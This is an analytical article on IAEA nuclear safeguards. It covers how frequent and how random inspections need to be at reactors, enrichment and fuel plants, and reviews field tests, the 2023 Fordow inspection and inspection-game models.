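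J. Cooley and colleagues estimated in 2022 that dropping the quarterly inspections at light-water reactors had saved "several hundred days of inspection". A saving of 300 to 700 days would equal about 2% to 5% of the IAEA's fieldwork in 2024. This is close to both the 2004 estimate and Gruemm's forecast, though Gruemm's forecast was for a different plan.

*Implementing nuclear non-proliferation in Finland* (Okko, 2015) reports that Finland's state-level approach had also significantly reduced routine international inspection, to about 25 inspection days a year for the IAEA and the European Commission combined. The 2019 edition (Okko, 2020) gives the same figure. STUK carried out about 40 inspections a year over 60 days, so Finnish facilities still had far more inspection than the international figure includes.

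A 2024 statistical analysis found a much larger effect. In a linear regression on the IAEA's annual figures from 1980 to 2022, each additional country under integrated safeguards was associated with about 176 fewer person-days a year, after controlling for the amount of nuclear material, the number of facilities, additional protocols and other factors. The result was statistically significant and barely changed without the number of facilities in the model.

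Taken literally, a saving of 176 days per country is hard to believe. Across the 69 countries under integrated safeguards in 2022, it would come to more than 12,000 person-days a year, close to the IAEA's entire field effort. Many of these countries have so few facilities that they can't have had 176 days of inspection a year to begin with. In the regression, each additional protocol also added about as much work as integrated safeguards saved per country. A country needs an additional protocol before it can qualify for integrated safeguards, so the number of countries with each grew over the same period, and their effects are hard to separate in a regression on worldwide totals.

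The result also failed its main robustness check. When the analysis used the number of inspections instead of person-days, integrated safeguards no longer had a statistically significant effect, and additional protocols appeared to reduce the workload instead of adding to it. A simpler model found about ten fewer inspections per country, but it left out the main causes of extra work, including the amount of material and the number of facilities, and explained little of the year-to-year variation. The regression therefore supports the view that integrated safeguards save effort, but it doesn't reliably show how much. It also can't isolate the effect of choosing reactors at random, because integrated safeguards changed several things at once.

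The savings are delayed because the evaluation that leads to the broader conclusion adds work at first. Sokolski notes that in Japan and Canada this phase raised staff needs for five years, for an eventual cost reduction of about 5%.

### Is a yearly check soon enough?

Critics object that a reactor may now go a year between inspections even though the IAEA estimates that a country could turn its spent fuel into bomb parts in one to three months. Thomas Cochran, writing for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center in 2005, accepted the estimate but argued that the timeliness goal should be one month, the low end of that range. By that standard, even the old three-month goal was too long, and a one-year goal is twelve times as long as it should be.

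Sokolski, who directs the center, goes further and argues that timely detection is impossible for spent fuel in any country with a plant, declared or hidden, that can make nuclear fuel usable in weapons. Finding that a country has no hidden reprocessing plant is less reassuring if the country has a declared one, as Japan does.

The IAEA replies that the conversion time is based on assuming that a country has a hidden reprocessing plant, and also that it has tested the processes and has the other parts of the bomb ready. The IAEA drops these assumptions only for a country with the broader conclusion, and the longer goal applies only while the IAEA maintains that conclusion.

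Gruemm considered a similar argument in 1984. He thought countries would be unlikely to accept the assumption that hidden plants do not exist, partly because a country could stockpile stolen material for later use. But he thought they might accept that such plants were only a remote possibility, and allow a lower chance of detection at reactors. He also suggested that if a country had to process stolen fuel in a declared plant, inspectors might detect the theft there. This gives the IAEA a partial answer about countries like Japan, though Cochran thought a significant quantity could go missing from a large declared plant within about a month without the IAEA noticing.

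The delay from lacking a reprocessing plant depends on how quickly a country could build one. Cochran cites a study from the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which found that a small, crude plant could be running four to six months after construction began and produce its first 10 kg of plutonium about a week later. A study from Sandia Laboratories estimated a preparation time of about eight months, with a staff of six technicians. On either estimate, a country that stole fuel just after a yearly verification and started building the same day could have plutonium before the next verification.

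Random visits reduce this gap but don't close it. In the 20-reactor example, inspectors would have a 36% chance of visiting the right reactor at least once in two quarterly draws, and they would still have to find the missing fuel. A patient government could improve its odds further by building the plant before stealing the fuel. Visits to the reactor would then offer little warning, so the IAEA would have to find the plant during construction.

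The critics are therefore right that one scheduled visit a year can't guarantee timely detection at the reactor. The relaxed schedule is defensible only if the IAEA would probably notice a secret reprocessing plant before it was ready. If the IAEA becomes less confident that it would, it should immediately return to more frequent visits, because it may have only months to detect a theft.

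## Unannounced inspections at enrichment and fuel fabrication plants

Spent fuel stays in a reactor's pool for years, so inspectors who come late can still discover that an assembly is missing. But at enrichment and fuel fabrication plants, uranium arrives in steel cylinders as the compound uranium hexafluoride and leaves in other cylinders or as finished fuel assemblies, so inspectors who count everything on the premises twice a year never see most of what the plant handled in between.

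The uranium is also easier to tamper with than a reactor's fuel, because these plants handle it in bulk, as gas, powder or pellets, which the operator can split, mix and repackage. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Fuel Fabrication Plants* (2017) lists ways an operator could exploit this, such as making hollow pellets, filling rods with natural uranium instead of enriched, changing the serial number on an assembly, or borrowing assemblies from another plant for the day of the count.

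The operator of an enrichment plant can also cheat without removing any declared uranium. Centrifuges enrich uranium in many small steps, and the operator connects them by pipes into groups called cascades. The operator could make highly enriched uranium for a bomb by connecting the cascades differently. The operator could also feed in undeclared uranium and take away the product. The accounts would still balance, because neither the feed nor the product would appear in them. Inspectors therefore need to see the equipment while the operator is misusing it.

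Secretly producing even low-enriched uranium is dangerous, because most of the enrichment work comes at the start. *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) reports that enriching natural uranium to 5% takes more than three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90%. A country that started with 5% uranium would need a hidden plant only about a quarter the size of one that started with natural uranium. The IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched uranium is 75 kg of uranium-235, and the agency aims to detect the diversion of that amount within a year.

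### Access to the centrifuge halls

In 1980, the countries that had centrifuge technology had to decide whether to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls. Inspectors couldn't rule out the production of highly enriched uranium from outside, but they might learn how to build centrifuges if they went in. The United States, Japan, Australia, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands spent more than two years on this problem with the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate. They called their work the Hexapartite Safeguards Project and agreed on an approach in March 1983.

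Gordon, Stewart and colleagues prepared the American contribution on access to the cascade halls in *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (1981), using a plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio, as the example. They considered 290 combinations of instruments, procedures and objectives and narrowed them to ten candidate strategies. In one option they examined, plant staff would carry a sealed radiation detector through the hall while the inspector waited outside. The visit would need almost no notice, because the inspector would see nothing secret. But the inspector would need proof of where the staff had taken the detector and how they had used it, and the team doubted this was practical.

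The project chose limited-frequency unannounced access, under which the operator admits inspectors to the halls within two hours of a request. Inspectors can make the request during an announced inspection of the rest of the plant, or arrive unannounced at a random time. For plants with a capacity of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, the project expected 12 to 15 routine visits a year outside the halls and 4 to 12 inside.

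Inspectors in the halls compare the pipes with the country's declared design. The IAEA's guide to designing enrichment plants says they look for rearranged cascades, extra valves, and new points where someone could draw off uranium. They also measure radiation and sometimes take samples of the uranium. Since 1996, they have also collected environmental samples, which can reveal traces of uranium enriched above the declared level.

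The two hours are a compromise. They give the operator time to cover sensitive equipment, and perhaps to disconnect a cylinder, but should be too short to rebuild a large cascade.

Unannounced access works best at small plants. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010), in *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues*, concluded that unannounced inspections can detect production of highly enriched uranium only if making a significant quantity takes about 20 to 30 days. If the production lasts T days and inspectors enter n times a year at random, the chance that at least one entry falls during it is

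P = 1 − (1 − T/365)^n

For a 30-day run, four entries a year give a 29% chance that at least one falls during the run, and twelve give 64%. For a one-week run, twelve entries give 21%. All of these figures are far too low to meet the IAEA's goal of detecting such production within a month with "high confidence". Environmental samples improve the odds because traces of the uranium can remain after the run ends, but the laboratory results may come too late to meet the goal.

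#### How operators protect their secrets

Some operators want to hide more than the compromise allows. When inspectors came to Brazil's Resende plant in 2004, they found large parts of it behind walls and coverings (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman 2014, *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*). Brazil and the IAEA agreed on terms for a visit later that year. A screen around the centrifuges need not ruin an inspection if inspectors can still see the pipes, which show how the machines are connected, but hiding the pipes too would defeat the purpose of the visit.

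Monitoring data can also reveal secrets. From continuous measurements of uranium flow, a competitor could learn how well the centrifuges perform. One proposal is for the instruments to send IAEA headquarters only a colored status each day. Green would mean that everything is working normally, yellow and orange would indicate partial failures, and red would mean that inspectors could no longer verify any of the material. The instruments would send the detailed data less often. This would protect the operator, but between deliveries the IAEA would have to trust the status without seeing the measurements behind it.

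### The January 2023 inspection at Fordow

Fordow is an Iranian enrichment plant built inside a mountain. In November 2022, Iran told the IAEA that it would connect two cascades of 166 centrifuges each and use them to enrich uranium to 60%. Inspectors confirmed this arrangement on 22 November. Three days later, the IAEA told Iran it intended to inspect Fordow more often and more intensively.

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) reports that inspectors then made unannounced visits on 16 and 21 January 2023. On the second visit, they found the two cascades connected in a way that was "substantially different" from the one Iran had declared. Afterward, Iran told the IAEA that it had made the change on 16 January, after the inspectors' visit that day.

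On 23 January, the IAEA wrote to Iran that it should have declared the change in advance. The Express Tribune reported that Mohamad Eslami, head of Iran's atomic energy organization, called the finding incorrect. His denial is hard to reconcile with Iran's own account of when it made the switch, or with the updated description of the plant that it gave inspectors on 25 January.

The inspectors found the change within five days, well inside the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium. A week's notice would have given Iran time to restore the declared connections, which would have been easier than at most plants because one of the two cascades had modified pipes that made it simpler to rearrange. The case also illustrates the risk of a quiet period after an inspection, since Iran made the change within hours of an inspection and the IAEA returned before the end of the week. The dates alone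 don't show whether Iran was taking advantage of the inspectors' departure.

The case offers little evidence about choosing facilities at random. The IAEA was concentrating on Fordow because Iran had just begun enriching uranium there to 60%. Bloomberg's *UN Started Stricter Checks After Iran Hiked Nuclear Enrichment* (2023) also traced the stricter checks to that decision. A lottery among all of Iran's nuclear facilities might have sent the inspectors elsewhere that week. It also isn't clear that the IAEA chose the dates at random.

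The case also does not prove that surprise was essential. The cascades were still running in the new arrangement when the inspectors arrived, and Iran might have left them that way for an announced visit. Iran had failed to report the change, which is less serious than diverting uranium. A government trying to make a bomb in secret would probably have been more careful.

### Short-notice random inspection at fuel plants

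Inspectors at a fuel plant mostly need to verify what comes in and what goes out. A resident inspector could do this, but the IAEA can't afford one at every plant. Short notice random inspections are meant to let the IAEA make technically valid statements about shipments and receipts without a resident inspector, according to *Some remarks relating to Short Notice Random Inspection (SNRI)* (Murphey, Emeigh and Lessler, 1991).

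Suppose a plant finishes a fuel assembly on Monday. On Tuesday, the operator files a mailbox declaration, a dated entry with the assembly's serial number and uranium content. The mailbox is a secure computer or other system that prevents the operator from changing the entry later. The operator also promises to keep the assembly available for an agreed residence time, say seven days.

When inspectors arrive for a random inspection, they first copy everything in the mailbox so the operator can't adjust the declarations to suit the visit. They work out which assemblies should still be in the store, count them and check their tags. They then choose a few at random, seal them so that nobody can swap them, and measure the uranium inside. If the measurements agree with the declarations, the inspectors also have evidence about assemblies that left the plant weeks earlier.

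Random, short-notice inspections work because the operator has to declare every assembly before knowing whether anyone will check it. If four assemblies made in March contained too little uranium, the operator risked an inspection of each one. Inspectors choose days and assemblies at random, so their checks sample the whole year's production, much as a poll samples the electorate. The result is a probability, so inspections that find no problems don't prove that every declaration was true.

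The inference holds only under certain conditions, which Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues (1994), in *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification*, set out:

- Every item must have a chance of selection. If inspectors never come at weekends, an assembly that the plant declares on Friday evening and ships on Sunday has none.
- The operator must declare what is in an item before knowing whether inspectors will choose it. An operator who can file late can wait to see who is at the gate.
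- The operator must not be able to alter or replace an item after the inspectors choose it. This is why they attach seals before they start measuring, which can take days.

The possible inspection days have to be frequent enough that at least one falls within every item's residence time, but inspectors don't need to come on all of them. If each assembly stays for seven days, one possible day a week is enough, as long as the operator can't tell which of these days the IAEA will use.

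### The test at Westinghouse

The IAEA tried the method from March to August 1993 at Westinghouse's fuel plant in Columbia, South Carolina. The test covered the cylinders of uranium hexafluoride coming in and the finished fuel assemblies going out. The mailbox was a desktop computer sealed, along with its keyboard, inside an aluminum box. Every working day, staff switched it on and submitted their data on a floppy disk through a slot. They also faxed the data to Vienna.

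Staff reported the "birth" of a cylinder when it arrived and of an assembly when they finished it. They reported a "death" when they connected the cylinder to the process or packed the assembly for shipping. In six months, the mailbox recorded about 2,700 births, deaths and other events for about 1,000 assemblies. For assemblies finished after February, staff made about 80% of the entries one day after the event and about 15% three days after, mostly because of weekends. Only about ten assemblies were already packed on the day staff reported their birth.

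Inspectors made eight unannounced visits. According to a later account of the test, *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* (1995), they usually came straight from Canada, where the IAEA has a regional office. This helped keep the visits secret.

On average, the inspectors identified the assemblies they wanted to verify about three hours after arriving. The plant held about 160 assemblies on each visit, and about 24 were still within their planned residence time. Of these, the inspectors checked about three with a gamma-ray detector and about two with a neutron instrument that measures the uranium more exactly. A visit lasted two or three days.

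Fishbone and colleagues concluded that both the mailbox and the surprise visits were practical at a large plant. The residence times were more of a problem, because the plant's schedule didn't always allow it to hold each assembly for the planned seven days until June and four days in July and August. About 20% of the assemblies it packed had been available for four days or less, and 1.5% for only one day.

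Even 1.5% is as many as 15 assemblies, and four can contain a significant quantity, since four assemblies with half a tonne of uranium each, enriched to 4%, contain about 80 kg of uranium-235. An operator who wanted to cheat would ship the falsified assemblies first, so the shortest residence time matters more than the average. An inspectorate should therefore treat each early shipment as a breach of the agreement unless the operator has asked for permission.

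The test's figures allow a rough estimate of how likely inspectors would be to catch cheating, which the test itself did not measure. With eight random visits in six months, an assembly that stays for seven days has about a 27% chance of being present for at least one. If inspectors measure five of the 24 eligible assemblies, an assembly that is present has about a 21% chance of being measured. Multiplying the two gives about a 6% chance of catching one falsified assembly. If the operator falsifies four, at different times, the chance of catching at least one is about 20%.

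This is low, but eight scheduled visits might give no chance at all, because the operator could limit falsification to assemblies that would leave the plant before the next visit. Measuring ten of the 24 assemblies per visit would raise the chance from about 20% to about 38% without any more trips. The main added burden would be time at the plant.

Westinghouse was also a cooperative operator in a country that already had nuclear weapons. The test shows that a willing plant can run such a system, but not how well the system would work against an operator who tried to evade it.

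### Brookhaven's proposal for enrichment plants

The mailbox idea began with enrichment plants. David Gordon and Jonathan Sanborn of Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, analyzed it in 1984 for the planned plant at Portsmouth. Brookhaven researchers returned to it in 2006 because the Hexapartite approach had no specific measures to detect an operator who enriched undeclared uranium to ordinary levels, even though inspectors were visiting some plants as many as 17 to 21 times a year.

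*Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) proposed replacing the monthly scheduled inspections with random ones. The operator would declare the contents of every cylinder daily and hold each cylinder for an agreed time, as at a fuel plant. Inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls on the same trips.

In one calculation for a plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, four combinations of visits and residence times each gave about a 50% chance of detecting the diversion of a significant quantity of declared low-enriched uranium.

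| Random inspections per year | Residence time of each cylinder | Visits × days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 days | 192 |
| 10 | 20 days | 200 |
| 14 | 14 days | 196 |
| 18 | 11 days | 198 |

The number of inspections multiplied by the time cylinders are held is almost constant, so an operator who wants to halve the holding time must accept about twice as many inspections. The IAEA would prefer fewer inspections and the operator would prefer shorter holds, and the proposal suggested 10 to 14 inspections as acceptable to both. With 14, the operator could ship after two weeks instead of the usual 30 days.

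To help inspectors detect undeclared production, the operator would also report almost immediately whenever staff connected a cylinder to the plant or disconnected one. Each report would give the cylinder's number, its weight, the station where it was attached, and the time. Inspectors who found a cylinder with no matching report would have caught the operator using undeclared uranium.

With two hours' notice, staff might have time to remove the cylinder, so the proposal added cameras at the stations where cylinders are connected. The IAEA could switch the cameras on when it announced the inspection, to record any attempt to remove evidence before the inspectors arrived. The cameras could also run all the time, which would let the IAEA compare the recordings with each day's declarations.

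In the proposal's example, the operator secretly devotes 20% of the plant's capacity to undeclared production. A significant quantity then takes 19 days. The researchers assumed that the operator would stop during the 14-day annual inventory check, which leaves 351 days for cheating. The chance that at least one of r random visits falls during the 19 days is

P = 1 − (1 − 19/351)^r

This reaches 50% at 13 visits. If the operator used only 10% of the capacity, production would take about 37 days and seven visits would be enough.

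The chance of detection is much lower at larger plants. An operator who misused the same 20% of a 9,000-tonne plant's capacity would produce a significant quantity in about two days, and thirteen visits would have only about a 7% chance of catching the misuse. The proposal suits a plant of the size it was designed for, but the same number of inspections would not be enough for a much larger one.

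The IAEA later adopted much of the idea. By 2010, it had a new model approach for centrifuge plants that included mailboxes and random inspections. It had also held a successful field trial at the Gronau plant in Germany. The IAEA's guide now says the mailbox approach can meet the same verification requirements with fewer inspection days.

### One random visit for several plants at Tokai

Japan applied random inspection to a whole site. At Tokai, northeast of Tokyo, one plant extracted plutonium from spent fuel, another converted it to powder, and a third made the powder into reactor fuel. Each plant had its own inspections, even though one plant's product was the next one's raw material. The site took up a large share of the inspection effort in Japan.

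Japan and the IAEA began planning a joint approach in 2004 and started a three-year trial in 2008. The approach divided the site into sectors according to the form of the material, as Kikuchi, Iso and colleagues explain in *The site approach*. Plutonium solution belonged to the same sector whether it was in the first plant's product tanks or the second plant's feed tanks. Each plant still kept its own accounts of its nuclear material.

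Instruments and cameras at the borders between sectors checked almost everything that crossed, and the operators reported their stocks every week or month. The IAEA then chose a time and a sector at random, and inspectors could enter about two hours after giving notice. The IAEA planned 30 to 36 of these inspections a year.

Inspectors could therefore check the same material at two plants in one visit, which made borrowing between them harder. The IAEA also kept inspectors at the site permanently, so their travel couldn't reveal an upcoming visit. Few other sites have enough plutonium to justify resident inspectors.

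The approach cut the work of Japan's own inspectors at the site by about 30%. The real reduction was probably smaller, because two of them had to stand by in case the IAEA called an inspection. Kikuchi and colleagues expected a similar reduction for the IAEA but had no figures to confirm it.

They also thought that random inspections alone could hardly guarantee timely detection at a large plutonium plant. The system depended on instruments that monitored the flow of material at every boundary, a heavy investment for a site that wants fewer inspections.

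### Measurement errors that no visit can cure

Critics of safeguards at bulk plants argue that the most serious problem is measurement error in the operator's accounts. This error grows with the amount of material a plant handles, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. At a large enough plant, the ordinary error is bigger than a bomb's worth of material, so a theft of that size could pass as measurement error however often inspectors came.

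The IAEA expects a good enrichment plant operator to measure the yearly balance to within about 0.2%. It treats a discrepancy of more than three times the expected error as a sign of possible diversion. A loss of exactly that size has a 50% chance of setting off the alarm. The Los Alamos figures below show what this means for plants of different sizes, in significant quantities of uranium-235.

| Capacity, tonnes of separative work a year | Yearly product | Expected error | Loss with a 50% chance of an alarm |
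|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 49 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 3,000 | 294 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| 9,000 | 882 | 3.2 | 9.4 |

Measurement errors are more worrying at plutonium plants. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to extract about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so a 1% error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. According to Kuperman and colleagues, a loss at a plant of this size would have to reach about 246 kg for the IAEA to have a 95% chance of detecting it with a false alarm rate of no more than 5%. That is enough plutonium for more than 30 bombs. The IAEA could make the alarm more sensitive, but it would then accuse honest operators more often.

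This has also been a problem in practice. By 1994, the fuel plant at Tokai couldn't account for about 69 kg of plutonium, much of it apparently stuck inside the equipment. The operator spent $100 million replacing equipment and recovering the material, and by late 1996 had reduced the figure to less than 10 kg. At Sellafield in Britain, a pipe leaked a solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed for at least eight months. The plant's accounting staff gave the first warning, but far too late to meet a one-month detection goal.

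The critics are right that more visits would not make the instruments more accurate. But an operator can exploit measurement error only by taking material slowly, in amounts too small to notice. Empty cylinders, dummy assemblies, false serial numbers and reconnected cascades are much easier to recognize, provided inspectors see them before the operator can undo the changes. Surprise inspections are useful against these faster methods, and so force a cheating operator to take small amounts over time instead.

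More frequent accounting can help against a slow loss. A plant that closes its books every week instead of every year has less material to measure each time, and a sudden theft stands out more clearly. But a full count of a large plant can take a week, so in practice the operator has to estimate much of the material while it is still in the pipes and tanks. Those estimates also have errors. One system at Rokkasho that measures plutonium during processing had a total uncertainty of about 6%.

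For the largest enrichment plants, the Los Alamos researchers preferred instruments that continuously monitor all the material. These instruments would do most of the detecting, and inspectors would make four to seven unannounced visits a year to collect samples and check the instruments for faults or tampering.

Such a plant would depend heavily on its instruments. Boyer and colleagues calculated that if the system failed for one week at a plant with a capacity of 9,000 tonnes, more than 16 significant quantities of product would go unverified. They concluded that a large plant could tolerate at most a week of failure a year, and a small one at most a month. If the operator had to hold the full cylinders until the IAEA confirmed that the data were good, inspectors could still check the cylinders after a failure.

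Neither unannounced inspections nor better instruments have enabled safeguards at plutonium plants to meet their own detection goals. Kuperman and colleagues therefore argue that countries should not build or expand such plants until safeguards can meet those goals. This is reasonable for plants as large as Rokkasho, where the uncertainty in one year's plutonium accounts could exceed the amount needed for several bombs.

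## How many unannounced visits are needed, and when

The formula for random entries to a centrifuge hall applies to any single site and gives the number of visits needed for a given chance of detection. It doesn't show whether those visits are best made on random dates.

### The chance that a visit falls during a violation

Suppose inspectors could discover a violation on d days of the year. A visit on a random day misses them with a probability of 1 − d/365, and k independent visits all miss them with a probability of (1 − d/365)^k. The chance that at least one visit falls during the violation is therefore

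P ≈ 1 − (1 − d/365)^k

The probability that four visits all miss a 30-day violation is (335/365)⁴, or 71%, so the chance that at least one falls during the violation is 29%, as in the centrifuge halls. The formula is approximate because two visits can be drawn for the same day and a violation that begins in December can run into the next year's dates.

| Days on which inspectors could discover the violation | 4 visits | 12 visits | Visits for a 90% chance |
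|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7% | 21% | 119 |
| 30 | 29% | 64% | 27 |
| 90 | 68% | 97% | 9 |
| 180 | 93% | over 99% | 4 |

Each extra visit adds less to the chance of detecting a violation than the one before. For a violation that lasts 30 days, the first visit adds about eight percentage points and the twelfth adds about three.

The period d includes every day on which inspectors could find evidence, which may be many more days than the cheating itself takes. For example, someone can break a seal in a minute, but inspectors can find the damage whenever they next check it. Extending d from 30 days to 60 raises the chance of detection about as much as doubling the number of visits from four to eight, so equipment that preserves evidence can be cheaper than more trips.

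### Random dates or a fixed timetable

Inspectors who come every four weeks make 13 visits a year. Because the visits are 28 days apart, at least one falls within any 30-day violation, even if the operator has known the dates for months. If the 13 visits were on random days, the chance of this would be only 67%, because random dates bunch together and leave long gaps.

With four visits a year, random dates work better than a fixed timetable. A fixed timetable leaves gaps of about 91 days, so an operator who knows the dates can complete a 30-day violation between visits at no risk. Random dates would give inspectors a 29% chance of catching it. The fixed timetable fails because operators learn the dates, not because the visits are evenly spaced. An operator who didn't know the dates would face a 33% chance of being caught (4 × 30/365).

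Regular visits are therefore better if the inspectorate can make them at intervals shorter than the shortest violation it worries about, or if the evidence lasts until the next visit. Otherwise, the operator can finish a violation and remove the evidence between regular visits, so random visits are better.

An inspectorate can also combine the two. It could set 13 possible dates, four weeks apart, and draw lots before each one, with a 4/13 chance of visiting. This would average four visits a year, though there might be two in one year and seven in another. Every 30-day violation would cover at least one possible date, so the chance of a visit during it would be at least 31%. The operator also couldn't use one visit to predict whether inspectors would come on the next date, whereas an operator who knows that there are exactly four visits a year is safe after the fourth. But a three-week violation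 could fall between the possible dates, while visits on four fully random days would still have a 21% chance of catching it.

### The planning model of 2021

The IAEA has worked on this choice with statisticians from the Jülich research center in Germany and Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Their paper *Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2021) describes a model for inspections that look for misuse of a declared plant. In the model, inspectors arrive at a random date and time, and the site gets short notice.

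The central variable, T, is the number of days that signs of a misuse remain at the facility. For any scheme of random inspection, the model gives the probability that inspectors visit a facility at least once in a year and the probability that they detect a misuse within T days of its start. Krieger and colleagues analyze four such schemes and recommend the one with the highest detection probability, unless the inspectorate sets other conditions. The model represents a limited budget as a cap on the number of inspections. Finding the best scheme is difficult because the planner has to search among different rules for choosing visits at random, rather than adjust a single number. Krieger and colleagues also built prototype software for this task, called TRIPS.

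T plays the same role as d in the simpler formula. If an operator misuses a plant for ten days and then immediately removes every sign, there is about an 11% chance that at least one of four random visits falls within those ten days. If traces remain until the sixtieth day, the chance that a visit comes in time rises to 51%.

Krieger and colleagues list maximum unpredictability among the conditions an inspectorate might add. It has to be a separate condition because a perfectly predictable timetable, such as the 13 four-weekly visits, can give the highest detection probability. But if the misuse leaves signs for 20 days instead of 30, an informed operator can avoid all 13 visits, and the chance of detection falls from 100% to zero. With 13 random visits, it falls only from 67% to 52%. An inspectorate that isn't sure how long the signs last should accept a somewhat lower calculated probability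 in return for dates the operator can't predict.

### The smallest inspection game

The formulas so far take the start of the violation as given. But an operator will choose the start time with the inspectors in mind, whereas defects in ordinary quality control don't depend on the inspector's plans. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model of this situation, in which an inspectorate checks whether an operator keeps to agreed rules and the operator may have an interest in breaking them.

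The same two authors had earlier studied such games for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) assume that the inspector wants to minimize the average time between the start of a violation and its detection, and that the operator wants to maximize it. One of their examples is a spent fuel store at Lingen, Germany, where the fuel sits in sealed casks. Inspectors verify the whole store once a year and are certain to find any broken seal when they do. Between these annual inspections, Euratom makes three interim visits at three-month intervals, and the IAEA can join one of them without saying in advance which.

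The table gives the months until detection for every combination of choices. An operator who starts on the date of a visit waits until the inspectors have left, so they find nothing on that visit.

| Operator starts | IAEA visits after 3 months | After 6 months | After 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the yearly check | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| After 3 months | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| After 6 months | 6 | 6 | 3 |
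| After 9 months | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The operator has no reason to wait nine months, because starting after six is never worse and often better. Call the probabilities of the three visit dates p₁, p₂ and p₃. The inspector wants to make the three remaining starting times equally good for the operator, since otherwise the operator would pick the best one. Their average detection times are

- right after the yearly check: 3p₁ + 6p₂ + 9p₃
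- after three months: 9p₁ + 3p₂ + 6p₃
- after six months: 6p₁ + 6p₂ + 3p₃

Setting the first equal to the third gives p₁ = 2p₃. Setting the first equal to the second gives p₂ = 2p₁ − p₃ = 3p₃. The probabilities must add up to one, so p₃ is 1/6, p₁ is 1/3 and p₂ is 1/2. The average time to detection is then 5.5 months, no matter when the operator starts.

By the same method, the operator's best plan is to start right after the yearly check with probability 1/3, after three months with probability 1/6, and after six months with probability 1/2. The two plans form an equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own plan. The inspector is least likely to visit on the last date because the yearly check will come three months later anyway.

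An inspector who always came at midyear would limit the average time before detection to six months. Choosing among the three dates with equal probability would also give six months, because the operator would start right after the yearly check or three months later. With no interim visit, the operator could have a full year before detection. The visit therefore shortens the time by six months, and the best randomization shortens it by another two weeks.

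Randomization helps more if the inspector can come on any day. The best average detection delay for a single visit is then 12/e, or 4.4 months, where e is about 2.718. The inspector draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and visits when a fraction 1 − e^(−u) of the year has passed. A draw of 0.5 would mean a visit 39% of the way through, in late May if the year begins in January. The visit never falls after the middle of August, because the yearly check is then close enough. *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game* (Krieger, 2008) studies what happens as the number of possible dates grows. For one visit, the average delay falls from 5.5 months with three possible dates to 5.1 with five, and approaches 4.4 as more dates are added.

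### An operator who watches the inspectors

In this game, the operator chooses the starting date at the beginning of the year and does not change it. Avenhaus and Krieger justify this by noting that a violation takes time to prepare. But an operator who has finished preparing can still wait until after an inspection to start. An earlier study for the same center, *On the Distribution of Unannounced Interim Inspections in Time* (2009), therefore let the operator decide at the beginning of the year, and again after each visit, whether to start at once.

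With one visit after t months, such an operator can start at once and have t months before detection, or wait until the inspectors leave and have 12 − t months. The inspector can limit the longer of the two to six months by visiting at midyear. With two visits, the best dates are after four and eight months, and the average time before detection is four months. In general, k evenly spaced visits give 12/(k + 1) months. Three visits give three months, which is the old quarterly timetable for spent fuel.

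| Average months to detection, if inspectors miss nothing on site | One visit | Two visits |
|---|---|---|
| Operator commits in advance, visits on quarterly dates | 5.5 | 4 |
| Operator commits in advance, visits on any day | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Operator decides after each visit, either kind of date | 6 | 4 |

The inspectorate gains nothing by also choosing its dates as the year goes on, because a visit that finds nothing doesn't help it predict the operator's next step. It can fix all its dates in January, provided it keeps any random ones secret. Being able to react gains the operator about a month and a half when inspectors can come on any day.

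Avenhaus and Krieger therefore recommend that a cautious inspectorate plan for the operator who reacts. It can then announce its inspection dates, because drawing them at random with the same average date would work equally well.

This is sound advice for a store with sealed casks, where a broken seal stays broken, but it would be bad advice for an enrichment plant, because the game assumes that every violation continues, or at least remains detectable, until an inspection finds it. An operator who can rearrange a cascade for 30 days and then restore it would do so between the announced dates, and even the yearly check might find nothing. So the choice between announced and unannounced visits depends first on whether the operator can undo the violation.

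Random inspections of German spent fuel stores were to be much rarer than one a year. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, the IAEA proposed a yearly verification and a 20% chance of one random inspection in between. That figure is more direct than the one to three unannounced inspections a year the IAEA had mentioned for Finland. The IAEA's arrangement with Euratom gave no reason for the 20%. An operator who broke a seal right after the yearly check and faced a 20% chance of a visit at midyear would have an average of 10.8 months before detection.

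#### Why the total should stay open

All the games in the table assume that the operator knows how many visits there will be. In *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections*, Krieger and Avenhaus (2018) compared a fixed number of visits with a number fixed only on average. In both games, inspectors must detect the violation within a critical time, and the operator sees each visit. They concluded that a fixed number has no deterrent effect.

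For example, suppose a year has two periods and the inspectorate must make exactly one visit. The operator can follow the rules in the first period and wait. If the inspectors come, it can break the rules in the second period without risk. If they don't, it knows they must come in the second period, so it keeps following the rules. Because the operator breaks the rules only when there is no chance of a visit, no penalty can deter it, however severe. If the inspectorate instead tosses a coin before each period, it still makes one visit a year on average, but the operator always faces a 50% chance of inspection. The drawback is that some years will have two visits, and Krieger and Avenhaus note that this approach may take more effort.

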